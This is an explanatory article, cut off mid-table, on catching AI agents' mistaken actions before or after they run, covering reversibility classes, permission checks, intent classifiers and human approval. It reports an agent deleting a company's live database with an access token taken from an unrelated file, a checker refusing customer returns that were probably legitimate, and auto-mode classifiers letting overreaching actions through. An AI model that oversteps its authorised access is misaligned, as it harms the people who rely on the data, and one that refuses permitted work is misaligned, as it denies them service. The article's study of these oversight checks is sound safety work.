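# Preventing versus repairing mistaken actions by autonomous AI agents

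## Two points at which an agent's mistake can be caught

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search function, a command line or a company's payment system. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again until the task ends. These actions can change things outside the conversation, so a mistake can delete a file or send money to the wrong account. Developers have two main ways to deal with such mistakes. They can check an action before it runs and stop it if it looks wrong, or they can let it run, look for problems in the results and repair any damage.

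Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* lists customer support as one use for agents, which can look up user data, connect to outside services and write back to customers. An invented case illustrates both approaches. Dana writes to an online shop that her kettle, order 4417, arrived broken, and asks for her $40 back. Her account also holds order 4471, a coffee machine that cost $180. The shop's agent has tools for looking up orders, refunding an order, charging a card and sending an email. It should refund order 4417 and email Dana to confirm. It might instead refund order 4471, call the charging tool and take another $40 from her, or send the confirmation, which includes her address and purchase, to a different Dana on the customer list.

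### The agent loop

The usual description of the loop comes from *ReAct* (2022), which introduced a way of prompting a language model to alternate between reasoning and acting. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). The context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) is the record of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The agent can also write out a thought, which goes into the context but has no effect on anything outside it. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last. For Dana's refund, one turn of the loop goes like this:

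1. **State.** The agent's context holds Dana's message and a list of her two orders. The shop's database holds the orders themselves, and the payment service holds the record of what she has paid.
2. **Proposed action.** The model writes a request: refund order 4417, $40.
3. **Execution.** The program around the model passes the request to the payment service, which moves the money.
4. **Observation.** The service's reply, confirming a refund of $40, goes into the context.
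5. **Next action.** The model works from the longer context and proposes the email.

There is a gap between the second step and the third because a language model only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent handles this gap. The model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the surrounding program, known as the harness, executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Until the harness executes the call, the action is only proposed and nothing outside the agent has changed. A pre-execution check is any test that can stop the action at this point.

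The second chance to catch a mistake begins at step four, once there is an observation to examine. Commercial tools already support checks at both points. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes "hooks", pieces of code that a developer attaches to fixed points in the loop. The PreToolUse hook runs before a tool does and can block it. The model then receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed. According to Anthropic's reference for these hooks, the PostToolUse hook runs after a call has succeeded, but a call can succeed in this sense even if it refunds the wrong order.

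Some actions last long enough to be checked partway through. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, describes systems that monitor a robot during a movement and stop it as soon as it breaks a constraint. Actions that consist of a single request, such as a refund, can only be checked before or after they happen.

### Fault, error and failure

"Mistake" could mean the model's wrong choice, the wrong entry in the payment record, or the fact that Dana has not received her $40. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives these things separate names. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a later failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error. Many errors never become failures, because the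 system either overwrites the affected part of its state before using it or never uses it. An error is *latent* until a message or signal indicates it.

Suppose the model transposes two digits and selects order 4471. Whatever caused the transposition is the fault, and it may never be identified. The error begins as a wrong order number in the agent's context, where it harms no one. If the refund runs, the error spreads to the payment record. Whether a failure has occurred by then depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The agent has failed as soon as it sends the wrong request. For the shop as a whole, the agent's failure is a fault in one component. Repair depends on the interval between the agent's failure and the shop's, because if someone corrects the payment in that time, Dana may receive exactly the service she should have had.

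In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the three terms to language-model agents and spell out what "correct service" includes. They specify a task by its goal, the conditions that must stay true throughout, the actions the agent has authority to take, and a budget. A run can therefore reach its goal and still fail, as when an agent refunds the kettle and then emails the wrong Dana.

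By these definitions, "preventing" a mistaken action is a slightly inaccurate term. Avižienis and colleagues use *fault prevention* only for keeping faults from arising, which for an agent would mean a better model or order numbers that are harder to confuse. A pre-execution check catches the error after the model has chosen wrongly but before the action is carried out. In their terms, checking beforehand and repairing afterwards are both *fault tolerance*, which means avoiding failures although faults are present. The two differ in how far the error has spread when it is caught.

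### A predicted result and an observed one

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) provides notation for the main difference between the two points. An agent takes an action *a* in a state *s*, aiming at a target *T*, and execution produces an effect *R*. The action succeeds if *R* realises *T*. A check before execution can use only the action and whatever is readable of the state, so any judgement about *R* is a prediction. After execution, *R* can be compared with *T* to the extent that the observation reveals *R*, but by then the effect has already happened.

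Under the first approach, the harness holds the model's mistaken request to refund $180 on order 4471 while a check compares it with Dana's message. The check finds a different order number in the message and refuses the request, giving the mismatch as the reason. The model then proposes refunding $40 on order 4417, which passes, so the payment service receives only the correct request. The same comparison stops the charge, since Dana asked for money back, and it stops the email if the recipient's address differs from the one she wrote from.

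The check worked because Dana quoted her order number. If she had bought both items in the same week and written only "the thing I bought last week", the check might well have passed the refund for the coffee machine. Letting a wrong action through like this is called a *miss*. A check can also stop a right action, which is called a *false block*. For example, if the warehouse had split Dana's order and relabelled the kettle 4417-B, a strict comparison of numbers would have refused the refund she is owed. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same two errors for detectors of every kind, calling them "unsignaled failure" and "false alarm". Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, count both as drawbacks of checking an agent.

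The two rates have different denominators. The miss rate is the share of *wrong* actions that get through, and the false-block rate is the share of *right* actions that get stopped. If 20 of 1,000 proposed refunds are wrong, a check with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5% catches 18 of the wrong refunds and misses 2. It also stops 49 of the 980 correct ones, so almost three out of four blocked refunds are correct. Althoubi points out that it is trivial to bring either rate to zero, the miss rate by refusing every action and the false-block rate by admitting every action.

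Suppose the wrong refund goes through. The payment service replies that it has refunded $180 on order 4471, a coffee machine. The mistake can now be caught without any prediction, because neither the amount nor the item matches Dana's message. The agent may notice this itself, or a *critic* may, meaning a model that judges whether an action is right. The shop must now recover $180 and still pay out $40. If the refund has not yet settled, the payment service may be able to cancel it. Otherwise the shop has to make a new charge that offsets the refund (a *compensation*), and Dana's bank statement will show both. The agent can also write an account of what went wrong and use it in its next attempt, which is called *reflection*. A wrong charge can be repaired in much the same way, but the misdirected email cannot, because the other Dana has read it.

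A check on results can also miss a mistake or raise a false alarm, and here a false alarm is the more awkward error. If a critic wrongly flags a correct refund, the repair takes back money that Dana was owed, whereas the same misjudgement before execution would only have delayed the refund.

Researchers disagree about whether it is better to judge an agent's action before it runs ("pre-facto" validation) or after ("post-facto"). *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a design for a system that executes the actions of language models, argues for judging afterwards. It reasons that people find it notoriously difficult to tell from reading code whether it will do the right thing, and often much easier to judge by looking at what it did. The paper concedes that running actions unchecked is unacceptable in many applications, so its design adds an undo function and, for actions that can't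 be undone, limits on what the agent can access. For example, a user might let an agent read emails but not send them, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to a bank account.

Althoubi argues for catching mistakes before the action runs, because checking the results only helps if the mistake shows in them. For example, an agent may ask to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file that has shifted by one line since the agent last read it. The edit then overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. Althoubi calls this a *silent failure*, an action that takes effect on the wrong target without giving any signal that would trigger a repair. An agent whose action is wrongly refused, by contrast, can still try again.

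Each argument holds for some actions. Patil and colleagues are right where the mistake is visible in the result, as in a garbled chart. Althoubi is right where a wrong action produces the same reply as a right one, as happens in many business systems. If the payment service had answered only "refund successful", the reply would not have revealed the mistake. But Althoubi's kind of check covers only whether an action, as written, is valid and unambiguous, not whether the user wanted it. Refunding order 4471 is a valid request. A wrongful refusal can also cause losses. If a check blocks an instruction to sell a falling share, the loss grows with every minute of delay.

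An agent can also have the evidence in view and fail to use it. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two of its observations showed what had gone wrong, but it acted on neither.

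### Where the approaches come from, and how they combine

Checking an action before it happens is common in computer security and ordinary software design. Avižienis and colleagues describe a security policy as a set of constraints that a system or an organisation must adhere to, and enforcing one often means deciding whether a request is authorised before granting it. In everyday software, the check is often done by a person, who looks over the recipient and text of an email before pressing "Send". Some early web agents also relied on human confirmation. Fang and colleagues cite SeeAct, which required its user to validate every action by hand, and they object that this wears out the user and leaves the agent with little autonomy. They propose an automated check that operates only on actions with serious consequences and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Checking authorisation alone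 would not have helped Dana, though, because the shop's agent has permission to refund any of her orders, including the wrong one.

The idea of repairing mistakes afterwards comes from databases and fault-tolerant computing. Brian Randell's 1975 paper on recovery blocks, which Wang and colleagues cite, describes a program that runs a step, tests the outcome, and, if the test fails, restores the earlier state and tries an alternative. "Sagas", which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987, divide a long transaction into steps and pair each step with another that offsets its effects. Trial-and-error learning became part of this approach much later, notably with Reflexion, a 2023 method by Noah Shinn and colleagues in which an agent stores written feedback from a failed attempt and uses it in the next.

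A system can catch mistakes at both points. *Agent System Operations* (2026) includes both interception before execution and recovery afterward in one scheme for running agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes one check that decides whether a tool call should proceed and another that inspects its side effects. At each step, *Sentry* (2026) examines the agent's current action and the five most recent cycles of reasoning, action and observation. If the action is invalid, it returns the action to the agent for correction. If the action is valid, it searches the recent history for signs of trouble, such as repetition or unsupported claims.

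A second check helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. Wang and colleagues write the probability that a mistake slips past both as Pr(*M*₁) × Pr(*M*₂ | *M*₁), where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are misses by the first and second check. Suppose the check before a refund misses 10% of wrong refunds and the check on results misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 2% of wrong refunds escape both. But if both checks rely on the same order record, and that record lists Dana's kettle under the wrong number, the second check will tend to pass whatever the first one passed, and the share of wrong refunds that escape both rises towards 10%.

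## Which actions can be undone

Only some mistakes can be repaired afterwards. The shop can repair Dana's wrong refund, for example, but not the misdirected email. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify an agent's actions before they run, according to whether they can be undone, and test some of their classifications on real files, databases and browsers. They treat whether a mistake can be undone as separate from how serious it is. A shop can refund a wrongful charge of $10,000, but the cardholder may have missed a rent payment in the meantime.

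### Three requirements and five classes

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for restoring things exactly as they were:

1. A full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

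Suppose a shop's agent overwrites Dana's delivery address. Undoing the change requires a record of the old address, such as a log, and permission to edit addresses, which may be limited to administrators. Even then, restoring the address won't reverse a delivery that a courier has already made to the wrong house.

The requirements define the second of five classes, R0 to R4. The examples below are mostly from Dana's shop.

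| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Looking up order 4417 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the earlier state, with all three requirements met | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Refunding the wrong order, if the shop can charge the money back |
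| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort; also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects | Ask every time | Revoking a colleague's access |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation | Emailing Dana's address to a stranger |

A class describes what follows if the call succeeds as requested. It doesn't indicate whether the request was right, so emailing the correct Dana is also R4.

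### Why the tool's name is not enough

The same tool can belong in different classes depending on its arguments. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier, a program that applies fixed rules without consulting a model, starts from the tool's broadest effect. It lowers the class only if the arguments match a narrowly defined safe form, such as asking a file editor to preview a change without saving it. Database queries are harder to classify because a query that begins with SELECT, normally a command for reading data, can call a function that changes data. If an action has several effects, the highest class applies. A tool the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4 unless trusted information from its developer supports a lower class.

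Whether an action can be undone also depends on the setting. An edit to a private file can count as R1 if the system first saves a copy and confirms that it was saved. If the copy fails, the edit keeps its original class. Copies also expire. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, keeps daily backups for six days and monthly ones for 89, according to its help page *Backups*, so a customer who relies on daily backups has less than a week to notice a mistake.

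Saving a copy does not let an agent undo a sent email, because the recipient still has the message even if the agent deletes it from its own records. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in class R4. When a notification is incidental, as when editing a shared document alerts its followers, they classify the action only by whether the edit itself is recoverable. They acknowledge that a reviewer who counted every notification might choose a higher class.

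Whether closing a browser tab can be undone depends on details that the agent may not know, so no single classification fits every page. Waghmare and Sufi entered drafts into web forms, closed the tab and tried to get the text back. Reopening the tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. If the page had saved every change to the browser's local storage, the text returned in all three. The browsers were configured differently, which may explain some of the differences between them.

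### Restoring a file without erasing later work

Suppose an agent makes a mistaken edit to a report, and a colleague adds a paragraph before anyone notices the mistake. Restoring the version from before the agent's edit would remove both the mistake and the colleague's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing such an edit on four versions of a small text file. The first restored the saved copy regardless of what had happened since. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file after the agent. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's changes from later ones. All four files gave the same results:

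| Later edit by a colleague | Restore the copy regardless | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | No change made; mistake remains | Mistake removed, colleague's work kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's work erased | No change made; mistake remains | No change made; mistake remains |

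Similar problems arose with Git, which programmers use to record successive versions of their code as "commits". The registry, a published list of classified tools, labels making a commit as R1 because a standard command undoes the latest commit. The command worked in the ordinary case. But when the agent had committed in the middle of merging two lines of work, the command restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was under way. When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

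In SQLite, a small database program, the agent's tool created a table and the researchers then deleted it. This usually returned the database to its earlier state, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, an empty internal table remained. That result is acceptable but not identical, which supports the registry's choice of R2. If somebody had added a row before the deletion, that row was lost too. The database then matched its original state exactly, so comparing only the states before and after would have shown a perfect recovery.

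Undoing a change to an existing row required a saved copy of the earlier values. SQLite's own command for cancelling changes works only on unfinished ones, and the tool made each change final before it returned. Writing back the saved values worked, and it preserved later edits to other rows. If somebody had since changed the same row, a safeguard kept the newer value.

An undo therefore has to remove the mistake and preserve legitimate later work. These experiments were small, with two variants of each Git and SQLite scenario, and the later edits always came one at a time. They don't show what happens if someone else makes edits while the recovery runs.

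### Other classifications

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) addresses the same question for a different problem, where users change their request while an agent is working. It divides actions into four classes. *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. (The word usually covers any action that has the same effect done twice as done once, such as switching a setting on.) *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, *compensable* actions have a remedy that leaves an acceptable result, and *irreversible* actions have no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one.

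R3 has no counterpart, so an action that only an outsider can reverse has no obvious place. The two schemes also disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi class it as irreversible. Either can be reasonable, depending on the email's content. A second email can correct a wrong meeting time but can't undo the disclosure of Dana's address.

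Zhai and colleagues derive the penalty for an action that has already run and conflicts with a new request. It follows almost directly from their definitions. The penalty is zero for an idempotent action, and for a reversible one it equals the effort of running the inverse. A compensable action has an unavoidable penalty, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the new request in full. A better model can't reduce these penalties after the action has run. Developers can reduce them by adding a cancellation function to a tool or by moving the irreversible steps to the end of a task.

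They tested this on simulated tasks such as planning an event, using the model DeepSeek-V3 and changing the request partway through. One method went back only as far as the earliest conflicting action. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, against 3.17 for starting over, and discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions instead of 11.41. The method scored 3.70 when every available tool was idempotent or reversible, and 2.92 when only a quarter were. But the score of an agent that knew the revised request from the start also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, so the difficulty of undoing actions explains only part of the drop. The simulated tools also came with their classes already assigned, so the tests did not cover supposed inverses that don't work.

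Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, go further than labelling and have a program look for a way back before each call. Someone who knows the field first writes down what could undo each tool that changes anything, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for their confidence. The program then takes these steps:

1. It works out the current state from the database and the calls the agent has already made.
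2. It goes through the proposed calls, most recent first, and looks for something that would undo each one.
3. It scores each undo step *u*. An exact inverse scores *w*. An action that can reverse itself under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for a lasting cost such as a fee. Using up something irreplaceable, or sending something outside the system, scores 0.
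4. It gives the whole sequence π the score of its weakest step, φ(π) = min φ(*u*).
5. It refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

For example, an airline's agent might offset a flight change by changing the booking back and paying the difference in fare. With a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, the flight change scores 0.855 and passes. If the agent also proposes to email the passenger a travel certificate, the email becomes the weakest step, with a score of 0, and the program refuses.

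The three schemes compare as follows:

| Kind of action | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a record | R0 | Idempotent | Exempt from the search |
| Exact undo available | R1 | Reversible | Scores *w* |
| Undo leaves a lasting cost | R2 | Compensable | Scores *w*, reduced by the loss |
| Recovery needs an outsider | R3 | No separate class | No separate category |
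| Sending an email | R4 | Compensable | Scores 0 |

Kang and colleagues tested their program on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with six models in three industries. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. In the airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the retail tasks, five of the six did worse, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The program often refused returns and exchanges because they had effects outside the system. Customers may well have asked for those, so refusing them could explain much of the loss.

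Even the airline gains may have little to do with finding a way to undo changes. In one variant, the program accepted only exact inverses. The airline's list contained none, so the program refused nearly every change, yet scores rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 rise with the full search. The program also never carries out the sequence it finds. This matters because in Waghmare and Sufi's Git tests, the documented undo failed in some circumstances.

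### How often the classes would spare the user a question

Sorting actions by whether they can be undone could let an agent take the recoverable ones without asking and ask only about the rest. How much this helps depends on how many actions are recoverable. Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. It puts 333 of the tools (62.1%) in R0, 31 (5.8%) in R1, 18 (3.4%) in R2, 39 (7.3%) in R3 and 115 (21.5%) in R4. By this count, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are irreversible. These figures don't reflect how often agents use each tool.

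These labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a selection of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The disagreement was greatest for R1, where Sufi kept just one of the 31 tools and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and five to R4. The review isn't a reliable measure of accuracy either, because Sufi approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings. But agents may use R1 tools to change things without asking first, so if a tool is wrongly labelled R1, an agent could make changes with it that nobody can simply reverse.

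To estimate how often an agent would have to ask for approval, Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs by the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 1,209 runs without an attacker, their system would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times under a rule requiring approval for every action that writes data. The two counts were the same for the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The system lets only R0 and R1 actions through without approval, so if few of the actions that change anything are R1, it would ask about almost every change. Saving copies of private files first would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests.

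The system did better on attacks. In 29 runs, an attacker had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The system would have asked the user about that action in all 29 runs, and the simple rule would have asked in 18. The system would have asked in the other 11 only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. These results don't measure a reduction in harm, because the replay couldn't show whether a user would have refused the action or what the agent would have done next.

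### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, which is kept separate from the live system for testing, when it found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from an unrelated file to send one deletion request to Railway, which hosted the data. The volume held the live database and its backups. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

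Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The API, which the agent used, deleted it immediately. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Crane had created it only to manage web domains. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab replies that tokens with narrower access existed, but concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.

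The loss looked permanent to PocketOS. Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

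Railway could recover the database because it also kept disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab reports that it did so and that PocketOS was running again "with all their data". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch.

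The data loss was R3 rather than R4 by Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, because a record of the earlier state existed but PocketOS had no authority to restore it and depended on Railway's staff. Recovering the data couldn't undo what had happened at the rental desks on Saturday morning. Railway has since changed its API so that deletions made through it also wait 48 hours, during which the customer can cancel them. It now delays the deletion of backups too.

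## Checking an action before it runs

Railway's system deleted the PocketOS database because the agent's token permitted the deletion. A permission check is one of the simplest checks to run before an action, and here it let a mistaken action through. Other checks use more information, such as what the user asked for or what the action is likely to do.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost |
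|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or permission | The tool, its arguments and the agent's access rights | Allow, refuse or ask | Writing and maintaining the rules |
| Human approval | The proposed action, usually as text | Approve or reject | A person's time and attention |
| Intent check | The user's request, the proposed action and some of the history | A verdict, often with a reason | One or more model calls per action |
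| Trained critic | The task, the history, the current screen and the proposed action | A verdict and an explanation | Training data, then model calls |
| Next-state prediction | The current screen and the proposed action | An expected result and a verdict on it | Training data, then model calls |

### Fixed rules and permissions

Dana's shop could require a manager's approval for any refund above $100. The rule would take almost no time to apply and would always give the same answer for the same amount. It would stop the mistaken $180 refund for the coffee machine, but it would also delay a refund for a customer whose machine really had arrived broken. A mistaken refund of $90 would pass because the rule checks only the amount, not what the customer asked for.

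Rules are also useful for deciding which actions need a closer look. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes rules of this kind in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Tools that only read or search pass automatically, along with anything the user has chosen to allow. Edits to files inside the project folder also pass, because the user can review them through version control. A model checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

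Users often write rules that are too broad. A rule that allows any Python program also allows anything a Python program can do, including deleting files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. In its count, 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules like the Python one, which allow nearly as much. Auto mode ignores these broad rules so that the commands still reach the model.

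Rules do poorly when an agent works by tapping on a screen, because the same tap can open a photo or confirm a payment. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rule-based checker correctly classified 57.8% of 204 recorded phone tasks. Half the tasks were unsafe, so guessing would have achieved about 50%.

### Human approval

Asking the person who gave the instruction seems the safest check because that person knows best what it meant, although users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts in its account of building auto mode, and a 97% rate in August 2026. These figures don't prove that users are careless, because most of the proposed actions are probably harmless. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, although a plan may give them more to disagree with than a single command does.

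A better test is to plant a command that people should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode's classifier, a model that allows or blocks actions, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Asking less often might therefore help, but testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

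The two checks also tended to miss the same commands. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If their misses had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. Using both checks would still have left 110 undetected.

Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers worked in a prepared environment where none of their own projects were at risk. The study also doesn't report how often either check would have stopped a harmless command.

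Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users may choose different modes for different kinds of work, so the check may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

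### Comparing the action with the user's intent

A model can take over the reviewer's job by comparing the proposed action with the user's request. The simplest way is to show it the request and the agent's run and ask whether the run is correct. Fang and colleagues developed a more structured method, InferAct, in 2024. Suppose a user wants blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, and a shopping agent is about to buy custom-sized ones. InferAct works as follows:

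1. **Wait for a consequential action.** The researchers list these actions in advance. In the shopping tasks, the only one is pressing "Buy Now".
2. **Infer the task.** A model receives the agent's actions and observations, *S* = {*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₘ, *o*ₘ}, but not the user's request. It writes down the task *T*′ that the agent appears to be carrying out, which here is buying custom-sized shades.
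3. **Compare it with the real task.** The model now receives the user's task *T*\* and judges whether completing *T*′ would also complete *T*\*. This only has to hold in one direction. Buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs satisfies a request for a vanity bench, but buying just any vanity bench wouldn't satisfy a request for a grey one with metal legs.
4. **Allow for unfinished work.** If the answer is no but the agent may be only partway through, the model judges whether it is making progress towards *T*\*.
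5. **Alert a person.** If the action fails these tests, the user makes the final decision.

Fang and colleagues tested InferAct with GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long out of date. In the shopping tasks, the better of InferAct's two versions made 98 errors (misses plus false alarms), compared with 117 for direct judging. The totals were 57 and 67 in question answering, and 22 and 36 in simulated household tasks. A simpler method, which used the probability the model gave to the run being wrong, made only 18 errors in the household tasks. InferAct's reliability scores imply that 71% of its alarms were correct in the shopping tasks, but only 44% in the household tasks. Each InferAct check in the shopping tasks took 4.1 seconds and cost 1.2 cents, compared with 1.2 seconds and 0.3 cents for direct judging.

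A more recent method requires evidence for each part of an action. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, call it ProvenanceGuard. ("Provenance" means where something came from.) It skips tools that only read information and checks the rest in three stages:

1. **The tool.** It must suit the subtask the agent is working on. If the subtask is to refund Dana, the charging tool fails.
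2. **The arguments.** Each value *v* must follow from some piece of evidence *e* in the request or in earlier tool results. An amount of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850. The values must also suit the subtask. The number and price of order 4471 both appear in Dana's order list, but they belong to the coffee machine, so they don't suit a refund for the kettle.
3. **The interpretation.** A model looks for other actions that the same evidence would support. It does not see the proposed action, which might otherwise bias it. If more than one action fits, the check blocks the proposal.

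If Dana had asked only for a refund on "the thing I bought last week", the third stage would block the agent's choice, because either order would fit that description.

She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with direct judging, and with a single prompt that described all three tests. They used 11 models and two sets of recorded runs. One set consisted mainly of requests that left out necessary information, and the other came from WorkBench, a collection of simulated workplace tasks. The averages were:

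| Result | Direct judging | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, incomplete requests (148 wrong runs) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misses, WorkBench (62 wrong runs) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| False blocks, incomplete requests (34 right runs) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The largest gain was on the kind of request the third stage was designed for. Stronger models did not always benefit on WorkBench, where GPT-5's miss rate rose from 2.3% with direct judging to 7.4% with ProvenanceGuard. But with direct judging, GPT-5 also interrupted 45.2% of the successful runs, and ProvenanceGuard reduced that to 13.2%. Some of those interruptions may have been justified, because a run can match the expected answer even though the request was unclear. The 34 correct runs in the other set are too few to tell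 whether ProvenanceGuard causes more false blocks.

ProvenanceGuard made an average of 3.6 model calls per case and cost 1.1 cents, compared with 0.3 cents for direct judging. It took 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small local model. It can miss two kinds of mistake. The second stage doesn't check the text of an email, because the agent has to compose it, so a false promise to Dana could get through. The first stage relies on the agent's own plan, so if the agent mistakenly plans to refund the coffee machine, a refund for order 4471 will pass that stage.

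### Intent checks in coding agents

Claude Code's auto mode, which includes an intent check, has been the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster, auto mode is meant to stop the agent from deleting it, because it could belong to someone else.

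The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve an action it should block. It removes the results mainly because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Without the results, however, the classifier can't check whether the agent found a job number in a list or made it up. ProvenanceGuard's second stage is designed to catch such invented values, and it needs the tool results to do so.

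Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second examines only the actions that the first has flagged, and reasons about them before deciding. Since the second stage can only release actions, it reduces false blocks at the price of more misses:

| Stage | False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions |
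|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 52 actions came from sessions in which Anthropic's employees had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. A miss rate of 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the code's shared history, which the user never mentioned.

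An independent test found much higher error rates. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) examined the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. It then gave the checkers the same actions again, along with an explicit statement of what the user had authorised:

| Product | Actions beyond authority | Misses, without → with statement | False blocks, without → with statement |
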